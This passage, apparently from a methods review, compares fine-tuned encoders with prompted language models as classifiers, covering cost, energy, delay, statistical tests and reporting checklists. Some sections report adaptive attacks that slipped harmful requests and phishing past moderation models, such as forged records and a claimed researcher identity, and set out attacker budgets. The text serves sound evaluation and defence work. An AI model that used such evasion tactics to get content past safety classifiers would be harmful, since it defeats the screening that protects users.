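| SST-2 | BERT | 94.42 | 147 ms | $8 |
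| SST-2 | Claude, with examples | 94.41 | 1,109 ms | $600 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 94.63 | 189 ms | $10 |
| AG News | Claude, no examples | 91.35 | 1,435 ms | $441 |
| DBPedia | DistilBERT | 99.40 | 133 ms | $7 |
| DBPedia | Claude, no examples | 98.83 | 1,128 ms | $752 |

The encoders were much cheaper on every dataset and at least as accurate on three of the four, but they weren't always faster. GPT-4o answered sooner than BERT or RoBERTa on IMDB, whose reviews are long, probably because the encoders ran on only two ordinary processors. The paper's summary says the encoders were better by one to two orders of magnitude in both cost and delay. The measurements support this for cost, but the gap in median delay was mostly smaller than tenfold.

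Valdes Gonzalez explicitly excludes training from the cost, and neither of his cost formulas includes labels. Training would have added little, since the longest single pass through a training set took 53 minutes on one GPU. That costs about $3 at the $3.52 hourly rental rate in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026). Labels could have added far more if they had not come free with the public datasets. The encoders used 37,500 labels for training and selection on IMDB and 623,000 on DBPedia.

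At an invented price of five cents per label, the IMDB labels would cost $1,875, and RoBERTa would need 2.3 million reviews to become cheaper than GPT-4o. The DBPedia labels would cost $31,150, and DistilBERT would need about 42 million texts to become cheaper than Claude. A company would normally label far fewer examples and accept a somewhat lower score, but the study doesn't show how much lower. Valdes Gonzalez suggests getting cheaper labels from a language model and training an encoder on them. At $0.001 each, 10,000 such labels cost $10, but the encoder will also learn the language model's mistakes.

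The encoder prices also depend on steady traffic. Keeping the same two processors running all month would cost about $137 at the same rate, even if no reviews arrived. Below roughly 163,000 reviews a month, GPT-4o would be cheaper even without counting the cost of the labels. Shutting the processors down between requests avoids this charge but delays the next request while the model loads.

### Energy per decision

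In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) measured how much electricity classifiers use. Their main dataset contains 378 public submissions about where Germany should store its nuclear waste, each assigned to one of 14 topics. For each of ten random splits, they trained traditional classifiers on half of the submissions and tested all the models on the other half. The eleven language models received only the topic names and the text. Four of them generate a chain of reasoning before they answer.

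Every model was already in memory when measurement began. The software tool CodeCarbon measured the GPUs' power use directly, estimated the CPUs' power use from their maximum rated power and how busy they were, and added a fixed amount for memory. The table gives the energy used in one run of 189 texts on a computer with H100 GPUs.

| Model | Accuracy | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on character sequences | 41% | Under 0.01 Wh | 0.01 s |
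| Linear model on sentence vectors | 57% | 0.12 Wh | 1.6 s |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 5.6 Wh | 36 s |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51% | 48.7 Wh | 164 s |
| DeepSeek reasoning version of Llama 70B | 46% | 702 Wh | 2,543 s |

The most accurate model, which takes its sentence vectors from a pretrained encoder with 278 million parameters, used about one four-hundredth as much energy as the best language model. The reasoning version of Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and was two points less accurate.

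The energy figures for the fastest models are rough because CodeCarbon recorded power every 15 seconds and some runs took a hundredth of a second. The processor estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, which would make the traditional models look less efficient than they are. Neither problem could plausibly close a gap this large. The results exclude training energy for both the traditional and the language models.

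The accuracy result does not carry over to other tasks. Zschache and Hartwig repeated the test on four public datasets with 200 training examples each, and a language model was the most accurate on all four. Its lead over the best traditional model was 2 points on emotions, 5 on news topics, 12 on film reviews and 25 on star ratings in Yelp reviews. On news topics, the language model used 34 Wh and the traditional model used 0.002 Wh. The language models may have seen these public datasets before, which is less likely for the nuclear-waste submissions. Qwen 2.5 7B's score of 1% on news topics also looks like an error in reading out its answers, since guessing among four topics would give about 25%.

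### Speed among models with no task labels

None of the 38 models in Aarab's BTZSC benchmark was trained on the task's labels, so they differ in speed but not in labelling cost. Aarab timed the models on a standard test set and plotted macro F1 against relative speed. He then split the plot at the median of each measure to find the models that were above the median on both.

Most of the models in the fast and accurate quarter are embedding models, which turn a text into a vector and pick the label whose description has the most similar vector. The best of them, GTE-large, scored 0.62. The best instruction-following language model scored 0.67 and the best reranker 0.72, but the large language models were slow. Only one reranker, a small one, was in that quarter.

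The way these models handle labels helps explain the result. For a banking dataset with 77 intents, an embedding model can compute the label vectors once and then needs one pass for each new query. A reranker, or an encoder that tests whether a label follows from the text, has to process the query with each label separately, which takes 77 passes. The language models processed all the options in one prompt, and Aarab took the answer from the next-token probabilities. They generated no text, so they were most likely slow because of their size.

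The plot's fast and accurate quarter depends on which models are in the benchmark, since adding ten slow models would change the median speed. That quarter excludes the 8-billion-parameter reranker, which is the best choice for anyone who needs the highest score and can wait. The plot includes no traditional classifiers.

### Does reasoning before the answer pay?

A language model that reasons before it answers generates many more tokens. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether reasoning improves guardrails, the classifiers that screen requests to a language model and its replies. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on 127,465 examples that have both labels and written reasoning. The model scored an average F1 of 81.35 when it learned to write the reasoning and then the label, and 81.42 when it learned to write only the label. With a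 smaller T5 model, the reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97.

Na also trained a 395-million-parameter encoder, LeanGuard, on the same labels. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 and 82.50 for published reasoning guardrails with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. LeanGuard's lead was larger at a strict threshold. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning model caught 10.1%. When Na had the reasoning model generate its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the label changed for only 5% of inputs, which suggests that the label was usually fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

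The two Llama versions provide the strongest evidence, because they differ only in the reasoning. The encoder's small lead could come from its newer pretraining, as Na acknowledges. He also suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning. The results cover short judgements by fairly small models, so they don't rule out a benefit from reasoning for larger models or for policies with several conditions.

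Na calculated, without timing the models, that the reasoning model needs about 100 times as much computation as the encoder. His formula assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole input again for every token it generates, but software normally stores the intermediate results for the input and reuses them. For a 500-token input and 100 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning model then processes 600 tokens in total and needs about 3.8 times as many operations as the encoder. The difference in delay could still be much larger, because the model must generate the 100 tokens one after another.

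### Why the measures of cost disagree

Price, operations, energy and delay are related, but a system can do well on one and badly on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a typed decision model called Decider Choice with language models that graded answers against written criteria. Gemini cost 357 times as much as Decider Choice and took 6.4 times as long. DeepSeek was less expensive than Gemini, at 73 times the cost of Decider Choice, but slower, taking 42 times as long as Decider Choice.

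Prices can also change while the models stay the same. The documented price of Decider Choice in October 2026 was half its launch price. At the launch price, Gemini would have cost only about 180 times as much as Decider Choice.

On rented hardware, cost is proportional to time. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* multiplies the GPU seconds per question by the hourly rate. On one set of medical questions, a small model took 0.30 seconds per question, or $0.30 per 1,000 questions, and the language model Gemma 4 31B took 2.50 seconds, or $2.44 per 1,000. But Gemma's time included repeating the questions to get more probabilities and another run in a second process, so one ordinary pass would have cost less.

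Electricity is usually a small part of the cost. In the energy study, Qwen 2.5 72B used about 0.26 Wh per text, or $77 per million texts at an assumed $0.30 per kilowatt-hour. Renting its two GPUs for the time needed to process a million texts would cost about $1,700 at $3.52 an hour each.

The usual ways of saving money affect each measure differently:

| Change | Price | Operations | Energy | Delay |
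|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing texts in batches | Falls on rented hardware; on a web service, only with a discount | About the same | Usually falls | Often rises, because texts wait for the batch |
| Storing results for repeated instructions | Same as above | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Switching to a newer GPU | Either direction | Same | Either direction | Usually falls |
| A price cut by the vendor | Falls | Same | Same | Same |

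Caching repeated prompt text mainly helps prompted models. The examples in the IMDB prompt added 278 tokens to every GPT-4o request and raised the cost per million reviews from $843 to $1,538. Those tokens were the same each time, so the vendor could have processed them once. Valdes Gonzalez left out caching discounts and batching, and batching could have made the encoders cheaper too.

Newer hardware can increase energy use. Zschache and Hartwig found that Qwen 2.5 7B ran more slowly on an H100 than on the older V100 and used more energy, 5.6 Wh compared with 2.6 Wh. But a reasoning version of Llama 8B, which generates much more text, used less energy on the H100, 80 Wh compared with 138 Wh. Running time predicted energy use almost perfectly when the type of computer and number of GPUs were fixed, but the relationship changes with the hardware. Adding GPUs shortened the runs without saving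 energy.

### From a single score to a trade-off frontier

To rank systems on accuracy, cost and delay together, Valdes Gonzalez combined them into one score:

U = (F1 / cost) × exp(−delay / τ).

A larger τ makes delay matter less. DistilBERT came first on every dataset, whether τ was 250, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds.

That result follows largely from dividing by cost. On IMDB, DistilBERT costs one sixty-eighth as much as GPT-4o without examples, so GPT-4o would need 68 times the F1 to make up for the difference, which is impossible even for a perfect classifier. A program that guesses at random, with an F1 of about 50%, would get over 100 times DistilBERT's score if it cost $0.10 per million reviews and answered instantly. Valdes Gonzalez presents the formula as a practical rule and not a universal objective, but it can't represent a user for whom mistakes are expensive.

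A trade-off frontier, also called a Pareto frontier, compares systems without deciding in advance how much money or time a gain in accuracy is worth. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. On AG News, DBPedia and SST-2, only encoders are on the frontier, though on SST-2 Claude with examples misses it by 0.01 points of F1, far less than the variation between training runs. On IMDB, all seven setups are on the frontier, because each gain in accuracy requires either more money or more time.

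Readers can then apply their own exchange rate. With delay left out, the IMDB figures give the price of avoiding one more mistake:

| Change of system | Fewer mistakes per million reviews | Extra cost | Cost per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT to RoBERTa | 21,000 | $21 | 0.1 cents |
| RoBERTa to GPT-4o, no examples | 12,700 | $810 | 6.4 cents |
| GPT-4o to Claude, both without examples | 3,400 | $332 | 9.8 cents |
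| Claude without examples to Claude with examples | 300 | $945 | $3.15 |

On IMDB, RoBERTa is the better choice if each mistake costs five cents, but Claude without examples is better if each costs a dollar. Valdes Gonzalez calls fine-tuned encoders the dominant choice on this dataset after accounting for cost and response time, but this holds only if mistakes are cheap. On the other three datasets, the best encoder is cheaper than the language models and at least as accurate, so the cost of a mistake doesn't affect the choice.

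The choice of measures affects which classifiers are on the frontier. If the plot shows only accuracy and delay, GPT-4o dominates both BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB. Median delay also doesn't show the slowest responses. The median for AG News requests to Claude with examples was one second, but one in 100 took more than 5.7 seconds. The plot also leaves out building costs unless the cost axis shows the total for a stated number of items, in which case the frontier for 10,000 emails can differ from the frontier for 10 million.

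A frontier based only on clean accuracy and cost can also exclude the system that performs best under attack. In the earlier invented test, the encoder caught slightly more phishing than the language model before any attack, but less when an attacker searched for weaknesses in each. If the encoder is also cheaper, it dominates the language model on such a plot. Adding detection under attack puts both systems on the frontier, and the provider then has to decide how often it expects such attacks. If the provider strengthens the encoder by training it on attacked emails, the building cost should include that work, and the new version needs its own point on the plot.

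## Noise, repeated runs and statistical tests

A classifier's score would change somewhat with different test items, another training run or a second set of replies. If an encoder labels 94% of emails correctly and a language model 91%, the gap may be due to chance. A statistical test can help rule that out, but only for the kinds of variation it accounts for.

### Where the variation comes from

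| Source of variation | Classifiers affected | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | All | Resample the test items |
| Training seed, which sets the label layer's starting weights and the order of the examples | Fine-tuned encoders and language models; hardly any effect on a linear model | Train again with new seeds |
| Choice of labelled examples | All trained models, and prompted models with examples in the prompt | Draw new samples of examples |
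| Prompt wording and format | Prompted language models and typed decision models | Try other wordings |
| Random differences between replies to the same request | Prompted language models and some hosted decision models | Send the request again |
| Randomness in the attack | All, if the attack makes random choices | Run the attack again |
| Unannounced changes by the vendor | Hosted models | Resend a fixed set of items at intervals |

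The size of each effect varies widely. When Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa on full datasets with five seeds, the standard deviation of its macro F1 was between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Training can be much less stable with only 500 labels. On one dataset used by Šuppa and Kopčan, a fine-tuned encoder averaged 30.8 points with a standard deviation of 9.5.

Iqbal and colleagues also sent Jev the same 500 items from each dataset four times. It gave the same label for 96.4% to 99.8% of them, but exactly the same probabilities for only 19% to 87%. Their local language models returned identical probabilities when they scored 50 items twice. Running such a model three times therefore gives a standard deviation of zero, but this doesn't mean its score is exact.

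Changes to hosted models are harder to detect. Users can't choose to stay on one version of Jev, although every call in the study returned the same version number. To detect a change, a researcher can resend a set of test items at the end of a study and compare the share of labels that changed with the share that normally changes between two immediate repeats.

### Three training seeds and three prompts

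Suppose a study trains an encoder with three seeds, tries three prompts on a language model, and reports a mean and standard deviation for each. The encoder's standard deviation measures variation across training seeds, while the language model's measures variation across prompts.

Seeds are arbitrary, so three training runs are a sample of the runs that the same procedure could produce. Their mean estimates the score someone else would get by repeating the training. On financial sentiment, three of the DeBERTa runs scored 87.0, 85.4 and 85.7, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With three runs, the 95% interval for the long-run mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, or 2.1 points here. With ten runs, it would extend only 0.7 standard deviations.

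Prompts are not usually a random sample. On the same dataset, Qwen3.5-4B's scores in three formats had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, mostly because one of the formats was Tev1-4B's, which worked poorly for Qwen3.5-4B. This spread doesn't predict the score a user will get, because a user can pick the best format on labelled validation data and use only that one.

Prompts are more like random seeds when they come from a repeatable procedure that involves random choices. Šuppa and Kopčan ran their automatic search for better questions three times on each of eight configurations, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.7 to 3.2 points. A fair comparison could similarly repeat the whole preparation for both classifiers, each time drawing a new sample of labelled emails, retraining the encoder and rewriting the prompt from scratch.

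### Error bars for a single score

The usual 95% interval for a proportion p̂ measured on *n* items is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The usual confidence interval for accuracy relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using this interval on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The interval fails most visibly when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because its width is then zero.

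The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, has the same problem. Li and colleagues report that several forged records got none of the 79 harmful requests flagged by Jev past it, with a bootstrap interval from 0% to 0%. Resampling 79 failures can only produce more failures. The Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends along with Bayesian intervals, is

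[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 0 of 79, it runs from 0% to 4.6%. The attack may therefore work on one request in 25.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. For right-or-wrong results, the bootstrap interval contained it 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval stayed at 95% or 96%. On real evaluation data, the bootstrap did better, at 86% with 15 items and 94% with 50.

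Repeating each request reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose a language model always labels 70% of emails correctly, always gets 10% wrong, and answers the other 20% at random, so its accuracy is 80%. The variance between emails is 0.11, and the variance between replies to the same email is 0.05. With *n* emails and *k* replies to each, the standard error is

√((0.11 + 0.05/k)/n).

| Test | Requests | Standard error |
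|---|---|---|
| 100 emails, one reply each | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 emails, ten replies each | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 emails, one reply each | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Treating the 1,000 replies in the second row as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3.4. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this mistake by resampling whole groups of related results. Emails from one phishing campaign should also be resampled together. If 500 test emails come from 50 campaigns, and a model always gets either all or none of a campaign right, the test has only 50 independent results.

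Understated standard errors seem to be common in evaluations of language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Averaging repeated replies can also improve the classifier itself. Thelwall and Yang cite earlier work in which the average of 30 ChatGPT scores for an article agreed better with expert judgement than a single score did. But the averaged version is a different system with a higher cost, because it makes 30 times as many requests.

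### Comparing two models on the same items

When both models label the same emails, a paired analysis compares them email by email. In this invented example, there are 500 emails:

| | Language model right | Language model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder right** | 440 | 30 |
| **Encoder wrong** | 14 | 16 |

The encoder scores 94.0% and the language model 90.8%, a difference of 3.2 points. McNemar's test uses only the 44 emails on which one model is right and the other wrong, because the other 456 don't show which is better. The encoder is right on 30 of the 44 and the language model on 14. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02. The difference is therefore significant at the usual 5% level. For larger samples, a common approximation compares (30 − 14)²/(30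 + 14) = 5.8 with a threshold of 3.84.

Ignoring the pairing would lose this result. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 emails, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.1 to 6.5 points. The paired standard error is

√(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))),

where dᵢ is 1 if only the encoder is right on email *i*, −1 if only the language model is right and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the mean of these values. It gives an interval from 0.6 to 5.8 points. The interval is narrower because some emails are hard for both models, and the pairing removes this shared difficulty.

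The paired bootstrap does the same for measures such as macro F1, which aren't simple averages over emails. It draws 500 emails at random with replacement, keeps both models' answers to each, and recalculates the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If some emails are related, the bootstrap should draw whole groups of related emails instead of individual ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models.

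Small differences still need large tests. Suppose two filters disagree on 10% of emails and one is truly two points more accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 emails.

Other researchers can repeat a paired analysis only if they have the results for each item or a summary of the paired results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing each model's standard error and, for each pair of models, the difference in scores, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the two models' scores.

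### Five successes in 50 against eleven

The adaptive search by Li and colleagues succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra, or 10% and 22%. Treating these as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.22 × 0.78/50) = 0.072.

The 95% interval for the gap is 12 ± 14 points, or about −2 to 26. Combining the two Wilson intervals, a method better suited to small samples, gives about −3 to 26. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and a very large one. Li and colleagues rightly say that the gap could be due to chance.

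A paired test might give a clearer answer, but the totals don't show which requests the search succeeded on. If both searches used the same 50 requests, two extreme cases are possible:

- All five successes against Jev were on requests where the search also succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. There are then six disagreements, all in Jev's favour, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03.
- The two sets of successes don't overlap at all. There are then 16 disagreements, split 11 to 5, and p = 0.21.

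The same totals can thus be significant or not. A further problem is that the researchers chose the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold separately for each system. The two sets may differ, and only requests in both can be paired.

When the search had access only to the final decision, it succeeded on 4 requests against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. The unpaired interval for that difference, about 5 to 35 points, excludes zero, which is better evidence that the search works less well against Jev. But the study included several searches, and picking out the clearest result makes chance differences look more convincing.

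### When no significant difference is not a tie

When Šuppa and Kopčan counted Jev as replacing 12 of 46 published methods, they compared the scores without allowing for sampling noise. They therefore also resampled Jev's test items and tested each difference from the published score:

| Result | Test sets |
|---|---|
| Jev significantly higher | 8 |
| Parity demonstrated | 0 |
| Jev significantly lower | 30 |
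| Inconclusive | 8 |

Jev scored at least as high as the published result on all 12 test sets where it replaced the method. Eight of these differences are significant, so the other four must be inconclusive.

Showing parity takes more than finding no significant difference. A researcher first chooses a margin, here one point, and then has to reject two hypotheses: that Jev is at least one point worse, and that it is at least one point better. At the 5% level, this usually means checking that a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1.

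On BIORC800, a set of 160 medical abstracts, Jev and the published method both scored 90.8, but this tie doesn't establish that they are equally good. If the score were simple accuracy, the 90% interval would extend about 3.8 points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 2,300 items, even with an observed difference of zero. A study with few test items will therefore often find "no significant difference" even when one model is better.

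The study from which Šuppa and Kopčan adapted their tests used a margin of five points instead of one, which makes parity much easier to demonstrate. For a phishing filter, the margin should be the largest loss of accuracy the mail provider would accept, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

These tests mostly treat the published scores as exact because the papers gave no intervals for them. The tests therefore leave out how much those scores would vary if the methods were retrained. This variation could matter where Jev is within a point or two of the published score, but it is unlikely to overturn most of the 30 significant losses, many of which exceed ten points.

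### Thirty-five tests fixed in advance

If a study runs 35 independent tests and no real differences exist, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. The prevalence-shift study by Iqbal and colleagues had 35 main tests. Twenty compared typed decision models with the networks they were built from, on macro F1 and calibration. The other 15 examined how calibration and error rates change when class proportions shift, for example when phishing rises from 2% to 10% of emails.

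The researchers used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 0.05/35, or 0.0014, the next at most 0.05/34, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. That result and all later ones count as not significant. Before the correction, 20 of the 35 p-values were below 0.05, and 14 remained significant afterwards. One result that lost significance had a p-value of 0.004 and a 95% interval that excluded zero, but its threshold was 0.0024.

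Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *evalci* offers both and applies them to every pair of models (45 pairs for ten models), including pairs that the researcher doesn't intend to report.

A correction works only if it counts all the tests, so Iqbal and colleagues froze their hypotheses, tests, settings and code before the final runs. They recorded a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. About three hours later, after code audits, they made one amendment. Two models had already produced test predictions, and their accuracies had appeared in the log, but none of the 35 tests had run. Among other changes, the amendment raised the number of bootstrap samples from 1,000 to 10,000. With 1,000, the smallest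 p-value above zero is 0.002, which is too large to pass Holm's first threshold.

The researchers also disclose that, before fixing the protocol, they ran Jev on the whole financial-sentiment test set while checking their code and tried early versions of the class-share tests there. The only two significant differences between Jev and DeBERTa in the final class-share tests were on that dataset. The researchers say that neither of the design changes they made after these checks depended on the direction or size of a test result, but readers still have good reason to give the two significant differences less weight.

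The class-share tests were fixed in advance but had a design weakness, because they used only 50 randomly drawn sets of class shares. On financial sentiment, changing the class shares raised Jev's calibration error by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.5. That interval accounts for the choice of test items but not the choice of class shares. The difference varied between sets with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the choice of sets alone gives an average over 50 a standard error of about 0.8. When the researchers later averaged over 2,000 sets, the difference was 0.4 points. They labelled this later analysis exploratory and concluded that the study doesn't show Jev to be more fragile than a trained classifier.

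### Labels that change without an attack

When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed. Almost all the changes were on low-confidence answers. If the second request had contained an edited text, a test harness would have counted some of these changes as successful attacks.

Li and colleagues measured this baseline by sending each unattacked item two more times. On moderation, Jev's decision changed in 1.0% of repeats, and the language models' decisions changed in 4.8% to 8.6%. On phishing, the rates were 0% for Jev and Llama Guard 3 and 1.5% to 5.2% for the language models. An attack success rate of 5% is therefore much stronger evidence of a weakness in Jev than in a language model.

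An interval that excludes zero isn't enough to show an effect when the baseline is above zero. A claim that the request came from a researcher succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 6% of the time, with an interval from 1% to 13%. Li and colleagues call this a small but real effect. However, the same model changed its decision on 7.5% of repeated moderation requests without any attack.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the baseline counts changes in either direction and includes harmless requests. A better baseline would resend the flagged harmful requests unchanged and count how many pass. This also accounts for borderline requests that the model happened to flag the first time but would often pass the second time.

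The baseline must allow as many attempts as the attack. The adaptive search made up to eight queries per request and started with those closest to the threshold, where decisions are probably least stable. If each unchanged request had an independent 3% chance of passing on each attempt, eight attempts would get 22% of them through, or about 11 in 50, which matches the number of successes against GPT-6 Astra. The real chance may be much lower, but sending the same 50 requests eight times each without the added phrases would measure it.

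## What a report of the comparison must state

A ranking of classifiers can depend on the labels, the readout, the attack or the threshold, so readers need to know all four to interpret the ranking. Tang and Zheng examined how often the first papers on typed decision models reported this kind of information.

They searched a preprint server on 24 and 25 September 2026, shortly after Jev's release, for "Jev" and phrases such as "typed decision model". They excluded an economics paper by an author named Jev and a report that mentioned the model only in a web address, which left 28 papers. They read each one in full, using language-model tools to help extract the data, and derived a 14-item checklist from the weaknesses they found.

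### Fourteen checks and the mistakes they prevent

Tang and Zheng scored nine of the items on the 27 papers that evaluate a model. For each item, they counted only the papers it applied to and left out any where they couldn't tell whether the paper complied. They didn't score the other five items because they couldn't judge them reliably from the text. The second item mentions a cascade, a system in which a cheap model answers first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one.

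| What to report | Papers that complied | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline that reads label probabilities from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 | The typed interface improved accuracy, when the underlying model did |
| For cascades, a cheap text-generating model as an alternative first stage | 1 of 5 | The savings require a decision model |
| A model trained on the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 | The best untrained model is the best option |
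| The spread of scores between models | Not scored | Two models are equally good, when the test is too easy to separate them |
| Agreement of individual decisions when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 | A stable total means stable decisions |
| Results with option names swapped or made neutral | 1 of 27 | The model follows the definitions |
| The origin of the texts and labels | Not scored | The score will carry over to new, real cases |
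| Exact model version and run date | Not scored | The score describes the model on sale today |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests | 15 of 27 | A gap due to chance is real |
| Choices made after seeing test results | Not scored | A score improved on the test set predicts new results |
| Calibration, if the probabilities are used | 13 of 17 | A stated 90% means right nine times in ten |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, by task | Not scored | Confident answers are safe to accept |
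| Thresholds chosen without using the test data | 7 of 7 | The measured error rate will hold on new items |
| Response time with and without caching | 3 of 20 | The model itself is faster |

Several of the items a report must state come from specific cases. In one study, Jev and its comparator each scored 100 out of 100, but the test had only 20 different questions, each asked five times. In a study of video quality, the researchers repeatedly redesigned the input after seeing results, which raised the reported correlation from 0.576 to 0.797. Another paper used an AI agent to write both the test texts and their correct labels. It also reported that Jev responded faster, but the typical gap fell below a millisecond once the system stored answers to repeated requests.

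*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* points out that the renaming test and the label-probability baseline depend on each other. A researcher needs to rename the options to notice that a model follows the names, and needs an ordinary language model as a baseline to tell whether this weakness is specific to typed decision models.

The counts describe nine days of hurried work, mostly on one version of one product, so they are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The perfect score for thresholds also excludes three papers that Tang and Zheng found unclear. Later researchers have applied the checklist to their own work. Iqbal and colleagues report that their study meets 11 of the 14 items fully and two partly, with one not applicable. The two partly met items are renaming, because they did not rename the options, and version, because Jev's users can't keep its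 version fixed.

### What general guidelines leave out

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader reporting guideline for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Its 32 items, agreed by 19 researchers, include how a study's team tuned each model, why the baselines are appropriate and how the team kept test data out of training. *REFORMS* also requires a report to state which population the claim covers, which Tang and Zheng's checklist doesn't. A phishing result from a bank's staff may not hold for university students, even if the study measured it precisely.

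Kapoor and colleagues did not write the guideline for companies choosing which model to deploy. They argue that a company can often check later whether its predictions came true, and that this is a better test than a checklist. Checking predictions is harder with phishing, because a mail provider may never find out about the emails its filter missed.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies of language models, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. Several are specific to prompted models or especially important for them, including how the researchers developed the prompts and on what data, how they processed the output, and when they queried a closed model. Researchers also report the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and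 testing, which helps readers judge the risk of contamination.

Many studies still omit such details. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review that applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine, found that they often left out prompting details and seldom reported sharing code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes similarly inconsistent reporting in radiology and notes that older AI guidelines don't fully account for models that can give different answers to the same input.

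Comparisons between model families have more differences to report. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared 14 decision models with text-generating models as simulated survey respondents. The study accessed the two groups through different services, and most of the decision models were deterministic, while the text-generating models sampled their answers. A report that mentioned only the output format would omit both differences.

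None of these three checklists has an item on attackers, although two of the 28 papers in Tang and Zheng's review study attacks. A comparison could therefore satisfy all three checklists even if the attacker saw the encoder's probabilities but only the language model's labels, or queried one model 1,000 times and the other ten times.

An older checklist, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), fills part of this gap. It recommends that researchers state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, test adaptive attacks, and plot the success rate against the size of the permitted change. It also includes doubling the number of attack steps to check that the success rate has stopped rising. That is a good way to look for the worst case, but it assumes the attacker can keep taking steps. A phishing attacker may be blocked after 100 attempts, so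 a report also needs to give the success rate within that limit. The checklist was written for testing one defence at a time and has no item on whether two competing models had the same labels or attack budget.

### A reporting table for two phishing filters

The table below lists the items to report when comparing model families, with invented results for a company that has 2,000 labelled emails and wants to choose between an encoder and a prompted language model. The test set has another 500 phishing and 2,000 legitimate emails, all unrelated to one another.

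| What to state | Encoder | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which method catches more phishing with 2,000 labels when attackers can query the filter? | Same |
| Version and dates | RoBERTa-base, trained on 2 June 2026 | Hosted model, version recorded with each reply, queried on 3–9 June 2026 |
| Label use | 900 to train, 100 to choose settings, 1,000 legitimate emails to match false alarms | 1,000 to choose the prompt, the same 1,000 legitimate emails to match false alarms |
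| Instructions | None | Best of eight prompts, all published; temperature 0 |
| Readout | Probability from the label layer | Reply must be exactly "phishing" or "legitimate" |
| Invalid answers | Impossible | One retry, then the email is delivered; 6 of 2,500 test emails |
| Threat model | Attacker wants phishing delivered, sees only labels and may replace five words per email | Same, with a separate search |
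| Budget curve: phishing caught after 0, 10, 100 and 500 queries per email | 94%, 84%, 65%, 48% | 91%, 85%, 72%, 62% |
| Success definition | The filter delivers an email it caught before, and two people agree it is still phishing | Same |
| Operating point | Threshold of 0.31; flags 1.1% of legitimate test emails | No threshold; flags 0.9% |
| Costs | $500 to build, $0.02 per 1,000 emails | $450 to build, $1 per 1,000 emails |
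| Uncertainty | Standard deviation of 2 points over five training runs, after 500 queries | 2% of caught phishing emails get through at least once when sent unchanged 500 times |
| Item-level outputs | Probability, label and number of queries for each email | Reply, label and number of queries for each email |

The company's headline could be "The language model catches 62% of phishing under attack, and the encoder 48%". If the language model catches 130 attacked emails that the encoder misses, and the encoder catches 60 that the language model misses, the 95% interval for the 14-point gap is 9 to 19 points. This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test emails but not for variation between training runs.

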